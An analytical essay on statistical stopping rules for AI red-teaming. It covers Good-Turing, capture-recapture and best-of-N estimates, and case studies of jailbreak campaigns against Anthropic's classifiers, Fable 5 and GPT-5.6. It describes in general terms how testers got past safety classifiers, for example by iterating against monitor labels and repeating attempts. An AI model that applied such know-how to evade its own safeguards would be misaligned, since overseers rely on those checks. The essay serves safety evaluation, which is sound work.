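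Panfilov and colleagues extend the curve to human testers and predict that their success will decline as models overtake them in capability. This forecast is much less certain than the measured trend. It treats a human as an attacker with a fixed score of 89.8%, while real testers learn from each success and reuse what worked. Four early Llama models were also far harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of how their developers had trained them, so general capability is only a rough guide to a model's resistance to attack. Human experts have also kept finding jailbreaks in newer models, including the one that the AI Security Institute's testers found in GPT-5.5.

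### What human testers have in common

In the same study, attack success correlated more closely with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with scores in science and engineering. The researchers suspect that persuasion and insight into people help an attacker. If this is also true of human attackers, many red teams have the wrong mix of skills. Most red-teamers employed by developers have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics, according to research cited in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, and most testing is in English. A team like that could run hundreds of null sessions without learning how the model behaves in Tagalog or whether it misstates tenancy law.

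Shared methods have a similar effect. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with researchers, found that most of them still studied single exchanges with a model, although longer conversations had revealed failures that single-exchange tests missed. Goals also differ between groups. In *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), professional red-teamers looked for ways a model fails, while hobbyists often wanted to make it obey, so each group would stop at a point where the other might continue.

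Testers also have to recognise failures. Ganguli and colleagues found that judging some of their crowdworkers' attacks took expert knowledge, and they weren't sure the workers had it. Automated red-teaming has a similar problem. It relies on classifiers to detect offensive replies, and Feffer and colleagues noted in 2024 that these classifiers learned from older datasets that cover only certain kinds of offence.

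People and automated methods seem to miss different things. Panfilov and colleagues note that human testers often overlook strange-looking inputs that algorithms with access to a model's internal workings can find, while automated systems have not produced some of the strategies that people invented. Like the railway experiment, this is encouraging for mixed teams. However, most of the evidence on human testers comes from interviews and observation. A direct test would give the same model to groups with different backgrounds and compare what each group missed.

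### Attackers may have the same blind spots

A developer could reply that a failure no tester can find is unlikely to trouble anyone else. Attackers read the same papers and use the same tools as red-teamers, so they may have the same blind spots. The 20% floor in the example is the chance that the testers never find a failure, and the chance that the failure causes harm could be much lower.

This is a fair point when the users closely resemble the testers. If a company tests an internal tool with a random selection of its staff, and only staff can use it, users probably won't trigger a failure that the testers couldn't.

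The reassurance that attackers may share the red team's blind spot is much weaker for a public model, because so many people can attack it. Suppose 10,000 people try to break the model and 99.9% of them share the blind spot. That leaves ten who don't, and one success may be enough if the person publishes it. The blind spot may also be temporary. Attackers can switch to a stronger open-weight model as soon as one appears, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems after such a release.

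Some failures happen without an attacker. In the earlier example, the bank's assistant told a fraud victim that they had no right to a refund. Customers will ask about refunds, but a team of security specialists might never do so.

A developer also can't easily check whether attackers resemble its testers. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match what attackers do.

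### Choosing testers on purpose

The calculations treat testers as random draws from a pool, but a team can choose its testers. In Van Rijnsoever's simulations, interviewers needed far fewer sources when they picked each one for the new information it would add.

Littlewood and colleagues support this reply with a proof that if two different methods are equally good when applied twice, using each once always beats using either one twice. With more methods, under similar conditions, spreading the effort as evenly as possible works best. Combined methods can do better than independence would predict if each tends to find what the other misses. In the second railway program, the mixed pair left 17.9% of the faults undiscovered, compared with the 21.7% predicted under independence.

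The proof applies only to methods of equal strength, though. When one method is clearly better, using it twice may work better than mixing methods. The team also has to know which testers miss different things, and obvious differences between testers are a poor guide to this. Programmers at two universities made the same faults, and models from different families shared nearly as many errors as models from the same family. The useful difference in the railway experiment was that one group read the code and the other ran it. This suggests that a red team should vary its testers' languages, methods and aims before varying their employers or the brand of model they use.

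A team could measure the difference by having both pools test an older model with known failures and recording which failures each pool misses. It could then choose the pair of pools with the fewest failures missed by both. But this test only covers failures that somebody has already found. The people choosing the testers may also leave out a kind of expertise because they didn't think of it. Choosing testers deliberately can lower *b* considerably, but the team can't show that *b* has reached zero.

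## Estimating what has not been found

A consecutive-null rule uses only the latest sessions and ignores how often each failure category appeared before them. If a team has found each category on its list ten times, it has probably found most of what its testers could find. But if a third of the categories turned up only once, the team was probably lucky to find those and has probably missed others that are just as rare. Several methods use these counts to estimate how much has been missed.

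### What the rare findings suggest

Suppose a red team's log contains 120 findings in 18 failure categories. Six categories appeared once, four appeared twice, and the other eight account for 106 findings. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next finding will belong to a new category by dividing the number of categories seen exactly once, *f*₁, by the number of findings, *n*. Here the estimate is 6/120, or 5%. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine, and Turing's colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

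The estimate works because, if the findings came in random order, each of the 120 was equally likely to come last. The last finding would have been new only if its category appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of six findings. It therefore had a 5% chance of being new, and the next finding should have about the same chance. The team doesn't need to know how many categories exist or how common they are, but the findings must be independent, and the testers and the model must stay the same.

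The 5% is a probability per finding. If the 120 findings came from 400 sessions, with at most one per session, the discovery probability per session is about 6/400, or 1.5%.

With so few findings, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that, however common or rare the categories are, the error is at most 1/*n* + 2.42√(ln 80/*n*) with 95% confidence. For 120 findings, this limit is 47 percentage points, which is almost no help, and reducing it to five points would take more than 10,000 findings. The typical error is much smaller. A common approximation for the standard error, √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, where *f*₂ is the number of categories seen exactly twice, gives about three points. Any chance up to about 11% would therefore fit the log reasonably well.

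The statistician Anne Chao's formula, *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), instead estimates how many categories are missing. For this log, it gives 36/8, or 4.5.

The formula comes from a simple case in which there are *S* categories and each turns up *λ* times on average. About *Se*^(−*λ*) categories will not appear at all, *Sλe*^(−*λ*) will appear once, and *Sλ*²*e*^(−*λ*)/2 will appear twice. Dividing the square of the number seen once by double the number seen twice gives *Se*^(−*λ*), the number missing. If some categories are rarer than others, the true number missing is higher, so Chao's formula estimates the minimum.

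The true number can be far above that minimum. In the earlier example with 20 common and ten rare categories, a team that stops after 13 sessions has on average seen about 3.1 categories once and 3.0 twice. Good-Turing then predicts 0.24 new categories in the next session, close to the true 0.21. Chao's formula estimates that 1.6 categories are missing, but nearly eight are. Most of the categories seen twice are common ones, so counting them gives little indication of how rare the missing ones are.

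Chao's estimate also depends heavily on how the team sorts its findings into categories. If a reviewer moved one finding in the 120-finding log, so that seven categories had appeared once and three twice, the estimate would rise from 4.5 to 8.2. If the move instead left five categories that had appeared once and five twice, the estimate would fall to 2.5.

### Empty logs and blind spots

Neither method helps a team that has found nothing. Good-Turing then estimates zero new categories per session, and the version of Chao's formula for logs with no category seen twice, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2, estimates zero unseen categories. These zeros come from a lack of data and don't show that the risk is zero, so the team has to use the rule of three for an upper bound.

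More elaborate versions have the same limit. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed form of Good-Turing to estimate how many theorems a language model knows but has not yet produced. The estimate can't exceed a certain multiple of the number already seen, so it is zero when none have been seen.

Neither estimate accounts for the team's blind spots. Suppose the model in the example has ten more failure categories that appear only in Tagalog, and nobody on the team speaks Tagalog. The log would still contain six categories seen once and four seen twice, so the estimates would still be 5% and 4.5. Both describe what the same testers would find if they continued, so neither can be used to estimate the minimum chance of a miss that blind spots create.

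Some methods can find far more vulnerabilities than others. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports a test in which manual experts found 12 vulnerabilities in a model, while an automated search with the same number of queries found 47. The automated search was still finding new ones after the other methods had levelled off. An estimate based on the experts' log would have covered only the vulnerabilities those experts could still find.

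### What two teams find in common

The overlap between two red teams' findings, which a single log can't show, gives an estimate of how many failure categories both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose two red teams test the same model separately. The first finds 20 failure categories, the second finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. The second team therefore found 75% of the first team's categories. If it also found 75% of all the categories, there are 18/0.75, or 24, in total. The teams found 23 between them, so one would be missing.

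This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that one team is no more likely to find a category the other team found than one it missed. That is rarely true, because some failures are easier to find than others and testers often share habits. Suppose a model has 40 failure categories. Each team has an 85% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each team finds 19 categories, with about 14.7 in common, so together they find about 23.3. The formula estimates a total of 24.6, which suggests that about one category is missing when nearly 17 are.

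The two teams in this example never communicate, but the estimate is still too low because their shared easy finds make the search look more thorough than it was. If they also used the same attack tools or read the same papers, the estimate would be lower still. A category that neither team could find affects none of the three counts.

If the teams instead deliberately work on different areas, their findings will overlap little even if together they have found nearly everything, so the estimate will be too high.

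*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for automated software testing, partly because independence fails and partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause. Red teams also have trouble telling whether two findings match. If a strict reviewer accepted only 12 matches between the lists of 20 and 18, the estimated total would be 30, with four categories missing. If a generous reviewer accepted 17, the estimate would be about 21, with almost nothing missing.

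Testers often share habits, so a small estimate of what remains unfound is a poor reason to stop when it comes from two similar teams, though a large one is still a good reason to continue.

### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers have studied these estimates more thoroughly than red teams have. Their main tool is fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software being tested. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helped certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing and no limit on the remaining risk. The company's researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

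In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed treating software testing like an ecologist's survey of a rainforest. Each test input is like a captured insect, and each kind of program behaviour, such as a crash or the running of a particular branch of code, is like a species. Good-Turing and Chao's formula then apply directly.

For the log of 120 findings, Böhme's related formulas predict that another 120 would reveal about 3.3 of the 4.5 missing categories and reduce the chance that the next finding belongs to a new category from 5% to 1.3%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 145 more findings instead of 120. A manager can compare these figures with the cost of testing, though they carry all the uncertainty in the estimate of 4.5.

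Testers who have found no bugs can also use counts of ordinary behaviours to estimate an upper limit on the chance of finding one. If every bug would show up as a new behaviour, the chance of finding a bug can't exceed the chance of finding a new behaviour, which Good-Turing can estimate. A red team could log every kind of response, including different kinds of refusal and partial compliance. For this to work, each kind of jailbreak would have to count as a new kind of response. Böhme notes that such guarantees cover only failures that the checker can recognise.

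Another approach is to measure how close each test came to a failure. In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez (2025) looked for software that leaks secrets through differences in its behaviour. Baez used the largest differences found so far to estimate the risk of a larger one, applying extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood. Red teams that score answers for harm could try the same. Scores that rise towards the threshold for failure would be a warning even if none crossed it, but a failure that appears without near misses would give no warning.

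### When testers learn from what they find

Many fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and build later inputs from them. Böhme tested the estimators with such a fuzzer on six programs, using 8.2 months of computing time in total, and found reasonably small errors. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the standard estimators put the risk far too low when the fuzzer learns as it goes. An engineer who relied on them might have to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer than they expected to reach the intended level of risk.

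The chance of reaching a particular bug rises as the fuzzer adapts, so an average over the whole campaign understates the current chance. Böhme and colleagues call this adaptive bias. Human red-teamers adapt too, and someone who finds a jailbreak usually tries it again. Suppose the testers in the example had repeated each of their six once-only failures to confirm it. The log would then contain 126 findings and no category seen only once, so both estimates would drop to zero, even though the team had learned nothing about what was missing. Confirmations therefore belong in a separate record.

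The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a test that opens up a new part of a program and reaches a thousand new pieces of code. The estimate jumps to 10.2, although a probability can't exceed 1. They solve this by counting the tests that reach any piece of code seen only once, instead of counting the pieces.

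Suppose a red team ran 200 sessions and all six once-only categories came from two unusually productive ones. The estimated average number of new categories per session is then 6/200, or 0.03, while the estimated chance that a session finds anything new is 2/200, or 1%.

Lee and Böhme compared the methods on eight programs, using a fuzzer that did not learn. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell below one in 1,000 after about six minutes. Their method would have ended testing after seven minutes, and Good-Turing after almost six hours. But their estimate is only a loose upper limit on the chance of finding a bug. In four programs with known bugs, it was too high by a factor of roughly 40 to 350.

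When the researchers let the fuzzer learn, no method was consistently accurate. One existing estimator gave results at least 100 times too low on every program. The others, including the researchers' own, were typically between 10 and 100 times too high. An estimate that is too high would waste a team's time, but one that is too low could lead the team to release an unsafe system.

Some researchers hope that the bias fades late in a campaign, once the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. From then on, they argue, the number seen once should be at least the number still missing. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this but has no results yet. The existing proof covers only the case where all species are equally common. The rule doesn't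 hold in the example with 20 common and ten rare categories. On average, the two counts there first become equal around the seventh session, at about six categories each, when ten are still missing.

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes an easier check, which is to recalculate the estimate with a different unit of testing. A red team could count by session and then by tester-day. If the two estimates differ greatly, the findings probably aren't independent enough for either to be reliable.

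### Stopping after so many irrelevant papers

Researchers have tested consecutive-null rules on finished literature reviews in which people checked every paper. A database search for a review may return thousands of papers, only a few of them relevant. Screening software learns from the reviewer's decisions and puts the papers most likely to be relevant first, so reviewers hope to stop before reading everything. Many stop after a fixed number of irrelevant papers in a row. Researchers can replay the screening of a finished review to see which relevant papers this rule would have missed.

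Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, object that a long run of irrelevant papers shows at most that relevant papers are a small share of those still unread. The number missed also depends on how many papers are unread. Suppose a team has found 400 relevant papers, and 2% of the unread ones are relevant. If 1,000 are unread, the team has missed 20 and found 95% of all relevant papers. If 10,000 are unread, it has missed 200 and found only 67%.

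Their alternative is to stop following the software's ranking and draw papers at random from the unread pile. The reviewer chooses a target, such as finding 95% of relevant papers, and continues until the sample makes it unlikely that the review has missed it. Suppose a team has found 190 relevant papers and has 6,000 left to read. It has missed the 95% target if at least 11 of those 6,000 are relevant. To rule this out with 95% confidence, the team must draw about 1,430 papers at random and find none relevant. If it drew only 200, it would have a 69% chance of finding none even if 11 remained.

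In simulations that began below the target, this test stopped too early about 5% of the time, as intended. On real reviews it saved 17% of the reading on average, while stopping after 50, 100 or 200 irrelevant papers in a row gave inconsistent results. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) also reports that rules of this kind often miss too many relevant papers or save too little work.

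A larger test found no run length that worked for all five reviews it covered. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, simulated 35,000 screenings of these finished reviews and measured the longest run of irrelevant papers before another relevant one appeared. This run averaged 2% of the records (about 100 papers) in one review and 31% (about 900) in another, and reached 61% in the worst single case. Reviewers can't tell in advance whether their own review will have short or long runs.

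Kempny and colleagues also describe a real review in which the researchers read about 2,900 of 35,353 papers and stopped after 100 irrelevant ones in a row. They later searched the reference lists of the papers they had included and found additional relevant papers among those they had skipped.

Reviewers still use such rules. *Addressing cancer survivors' information needs and satisfaction* stopped screening after 70 irrelevant abstracts in a row. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* draws on a procedure that requires both a minimum share of papers read and a run of irrelevant ones before stopping, much like the 10+3 rule for interviews. Readers often can't judge the rule because the review doesn't report it. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found that, of 96 reviews that excluded papers automatically, 57 did not state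 their stopping rule.

A red team could create an equivalent of the pile of unread papers by listing a finite set of attacks and drawing at random from those it hasn't tried. The result would apply only to that set, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's objection about size would also apply. FAR.AI's techniques, for example, can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If 299 random combinations all failed, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the combinations work, but about a million could still succeed.

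### Time to the first jailbreak

Recent work on language models has measured how quickly attacks succeed. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which can use software tools, on 176 prompts covering 44 harmful tasks. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies on each prompt and stopped at the first success. The researchers plotted Kaplan-Meier curves of the share of prompts broken after one strategy, two strategies and so on.

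This use of the curve avoids the problem with Barker's. Every prompt is at risk from the first strategy onward, and the event is a successful jailbreak. A prompt that survives all ten strategies counts as censored rather than safe, because nobody knows when it would have broken. Since every surviving prompt was tested with the same ten strategies, the curve is the running share of prompts broken. The survival method becomes more useful when some prompts get fewer attempts than others.

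The curve shows differences between models that have the same overall success rate. Suppose half of the prompts break within ten strategies on each of two models. If those prompts all break at the first strategy on one model and at the tenth on the other, the second model is much harder to attack. Talokar and colleagues summarise the curve by adding up its ten heights, which gives 5 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

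Stopping at five strategies would have missed some harm. Going from five strategies to ten raised the scores of all five models by three to five points, on a scale of 0 to 100 for how fully an agent carried out the harmful task. Even after ten, roughly 70% of the prompts had not succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant model. These results can't show what an eleventh strategy would do. One model also wrote all the strategies, so if scores stopped rising as strategies were added, the reason could be that this model was no longer producing new kinds of attack.

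### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

Attackers can make far more attempts than a red team can. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 attempts at each harmful request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Treating each request's observed success rate as its true rate fails for requests that have not yet succeeded, because it assumes they never will. A request with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

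Feng and colleagues instead assume that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, the same kind of curve that described strong and weak teams earlier. They fit it to the results of all the requests together, so the requests that rarely succeed help to predict what will happen to those that haven't succeeded yet. If a share *A* of the requests has succeeded within *n* attempts, the predicted share after *N* attempts is

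1 − (1 − *A*)(*n*/*N*)^*α*,

where *α* comes from the fitted distribution. Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3. Ten times as many attempts multiply the remaining 40% by 0.1^0.3, or about one half, so the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

The new method was tested on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two graders. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case, where 92.6% of requests eventually succeeded, the new method predicted 89.4% and the obvious one 77.2%. Nine of the new method's 12 predictions were slightly too low, so a developer should treat them as estimates, not upper limits.

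The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th. A red team that tries each attack only once could therefore dismiss the one most useful to a persistent attacker.

The beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted share eventually approaches 100%, even if some requests could never succeed. If no request has succeeded, the best fit puts every success rate at zero, as Good-Turing does with an empty log. The fit also applies only to the attack, model, grader and set of requests that produced it, so a new attack method needs new measurements. More attempts at known requests can't reveal a failure category that nobody thought to test.

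## Campaigns that reported nothing, and what happened next

The most direct way to check a null result is to keep attacking the system after the campaign ends. Other people did this for a few AI safeguards and published enough detail for a comparison. Most of these campaigns were looking for universal jailbreaks, so "nothing" means they found no universal jailbreak, though several did find narrower failures.

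We can't tell from these cases how often a null result turns out to be wrong. They became known because something followed, such as a public break or a government order, and campaigns that find nothing rarely make the news if nothing happens afterward. Three reversals could come from ten null campaigns or from a thousand. Some failures can also go uncounted, because a model that an attacker breaks in secret keeps its clean record. But even a single case can show that a clean record of a certain size was not enough.

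### Two months without a break, then one within a week

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI systems that check what a user asks and what the model answers, and block exchanges that could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a bug bounty on a prototype. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could use any technique. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

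The prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic built an updated version without most of these problems and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. About 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. The company then invited the public to attack the updated version for a week, starting on 3 February 2025.

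No participant got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

| | Prototype bounty | Public demo |
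|---|---|---|
| System | Refused many harmless requests | Refused few harmless requests |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in seven days |
| Questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Reward | Up to $15,000 | None at first; $10,000 and $20,000 prizes from the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

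The demo's participants attacked a different system, so the demo did not prove the earlier result wrong. It also doesn't show that the updated system was weaker. If the two systems were equally hard to break, and a universal jailbreak turned up on average once in 3,700 hours, the prototype's 3,000 hours would still have had a 44% chance of producing none. Anthropic replaced the prototype, so few people have had a reason to test it again.

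The demo is a clearer test of stopping rules. A team that stopped after three null days would have closed it on 5 February, and one that stopped after five would have closed it on 7 February, no more than a day before the first participant passed. If participants worked at an even pace, the teams could have reported about 1,600 and 2,600 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. Both reports would have been accurate, but concluding from them that no such jailbreak existed would have been wrong. Even if each day were an independent trial, five null days would rule out only a daily chance of success above 45%, by the exact form of the rule of three.

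The days were not independent or alike. Anthropic announced the cash prizes on the third day, so nobody was competing for them during the first two. The demo opened on a Monday, so most of the last two days fell on a weekend, when hobbyists may have had more time. Participants were also working through the questions in order. All 339 passed the first, and two who never finished got through the seventh. A daily record of the highest question passed might have shown that participants were getting closer to finishing, which a count of null days would not show.

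Anthropic argues that the demo was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and close the gaps those people found. The grader sometimes made the demo harder, because it refused to grade about 1% of submissions and 10% of those on the fourth question, but most participants just ran it again.

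### A successor with one serious flaw

Further testing found two broad classes of attack that the classifiers still often missed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, describes a replacement that judges each answer together with the request that led to it. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

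The 2025 demo also had a null result at the same stage. If its participants worked at an even pace, they reached 1,700 hours early on the fourth day and 198,000 interactions on the fifth, before anyone had passed all eight questions. The comparison is rough, because an "attempt" in one exercise may not equal an "interaction" in the other, and the testers may have differed in skill. But it means the new system's null result, taken alone, is no better than the old system's was shortly before someone broke it.

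Successful attacks give better evidence of improvement than null results do. When Anthropic changed the classifier to read both sides of the conversation, the number of successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half. Null results can't show such a change, because two systems with no recorded failures look equally good.

Some successful attacks were also less useful than they appeared. Certain jailbreaks reduced the model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%, so an attacker who used them would have had help from a much weaker model. Other jailbreaks reduced performance less, and Anthropic expects attackers to develop better ones.

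### The thousand hours before Fable 5

Anthropic modelled Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards on the same approach. When it released the model on 9 June 2026, the company said an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing" (quoted in ITPro). The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a technical report Anthropic published with the model, gives a more complicated account.

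Most of those hours went into attacking a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, in the public part of the bounty. Anthropic had fitted this older model with similar safeguards. People made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours, and succeeded on two individual tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. One part of the safeguards reads a model's internal activity and needs separate training for each model, so the safeguards on Opus 4.8 were not identical to those on Fable 5.

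Anthropic also notes that participants had no direct programming access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. The company's own automated attacker, which could go back, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their usual safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

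Outside firms mostly tested the stand-in too. Trajectory Labs found a strategy that got Opus 4.8 to exploit a known flaw in the Firefox browser and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version of the safeguards. The firm spent about five more days using a published automated attack method and found no universal jailbreak. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed.

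The UK's AI Security Institute got further with the launch version. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task using software tools. They could not reliably make it complete long tasks, and they were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

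The Institute was still making progress when the release date arrived, so its testing had not reached saturation. Any consecutive-null rule that counted partial successes would have required more testing. But the Institute had not found a universal jailbreak, so its work could still count towards the null result. Quartz (2026) later reported Anthropic's statement that the US government, the Institute and other organisations had tested the models for thousands of hours without finding one. That sentence does not mention how far the Institute had got.

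Anthropic makes a more modest claim in the system card, where it says it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be perfect.

### Whether Amazon's finding counted

Within three days of the release, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

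On 12 June, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic described the jailbreak as minor. In its own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company said the Amazon researchers had gained access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and called the government's response "way out of line" with what the researchers had found (Axios, *How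 Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, gave more weight to the fact that the jailbreak unlocked abilities ordinary users were not supposed to have.

The jailbreak that the government reacted to was narrow, so the null result, which covered only universal jailbreaks, still held. On 30 June, Anthropic repeated that nobody had found a universal one.

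Whether a finding counts as a failure also depends on how the categories are defined. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a list that divides cyber activity into four levels, from prohibited to benign. Finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find is "low-risk dual use", while finding ones they can't is "high-risk dual use". Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained would probably count as low-risk dual use. However, the system card, published before their finding became public, had described the safeguards as blocking dual-use work as well. The later list is therefore useful for judging how much harm the jailbreak could do, but it can't show that the safeguards had worked as intended.

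Alongside the list, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores zero, whatever its other features. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have scored highly, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner can detect it. This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but for a red team that counts nulls, a session could change from a discovery to a null because other companies' models had improved.

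Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Adding it changed the system, so evidence from before June no longer fully applied.

Anthropic entirely rejected a separate public claim by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous red-teamer who had posted screenshots of the answers. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said that Pliny had only gotten the model to continue after it refused, and that the classifiers, which are separate from the model, still worked. It also said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public.

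When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older model usually answers instead, so testers who don't log which model answered could credit a success to the wrong system.

### Universal jailbreaks in every round

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 without reporting a null result. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model. The case is useful because different testers worked on the same system, and one group kept finding universal jailbreaks after OpenAI had fixed the earlier ones.

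OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. Researchers tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark that asks a model to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. An attacker using it could complete 10% of the tasks before OpenAI changed the safeguards, and none afterwards. With the blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak, so the attack had not made the model less capable. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for over a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

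The AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without any loss of skill. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks by launch, but the Institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

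The zero on CyberGym is therefore a null result for one known attack. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, made the same point about the Institute's findings, telling Kahn that a patch "only closes those specific attack instances, not the category as a whole". If the Institute had only retested its old jailbreaks on each new version, it might have recorded a success for the safeguards every time.

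Unlike a criminal, the Institute's testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that judges conversations, see the exact wording of the policy, and watch in real time how the classifiers labelled their attempts. Kahn notes that this access probably made them faster. The flaws would still be there for an outsider, who might need much longer than a few hours to find them.

The Institute's results don't show that GPT-5.6 was easier to break than Fable 5, which the Institute had not fully broken after more than two days. Its statement on Fable 5 warned against such comparisons. The Institute had only a short time to test that model and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so the time it took doesn't measure how strong the safeguards were.

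### Why FAR.AI found none in the same model

In the week of 13 July, a few days after the launch, FAR.AI ran its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues used the same random and expert-guided combinations of techniques as on Grok 4.5. None was universal in any area, including cybersecurity. The result was the same for Fable 5, which was by then back in service with its new classifier.

The two findings about GPT-5.6 don't contradict each other, because the testers did very different things.

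| | AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Several rounds before launch | The week after launch |
| Access | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording and live classifier labels | The same service that paying developers use |
| Attacks | Developed over several rounds of testing | 1,500 combinations, fixed in advance |
| Tasks | Included long cyber tasks | Written answers to harmful requests in five areas |
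| Fixes | OpenAI was still patching between rounds | OpenAI had worked to fix the reported jailbreaks |
| Universal jailbreaks | Found in every round | None |

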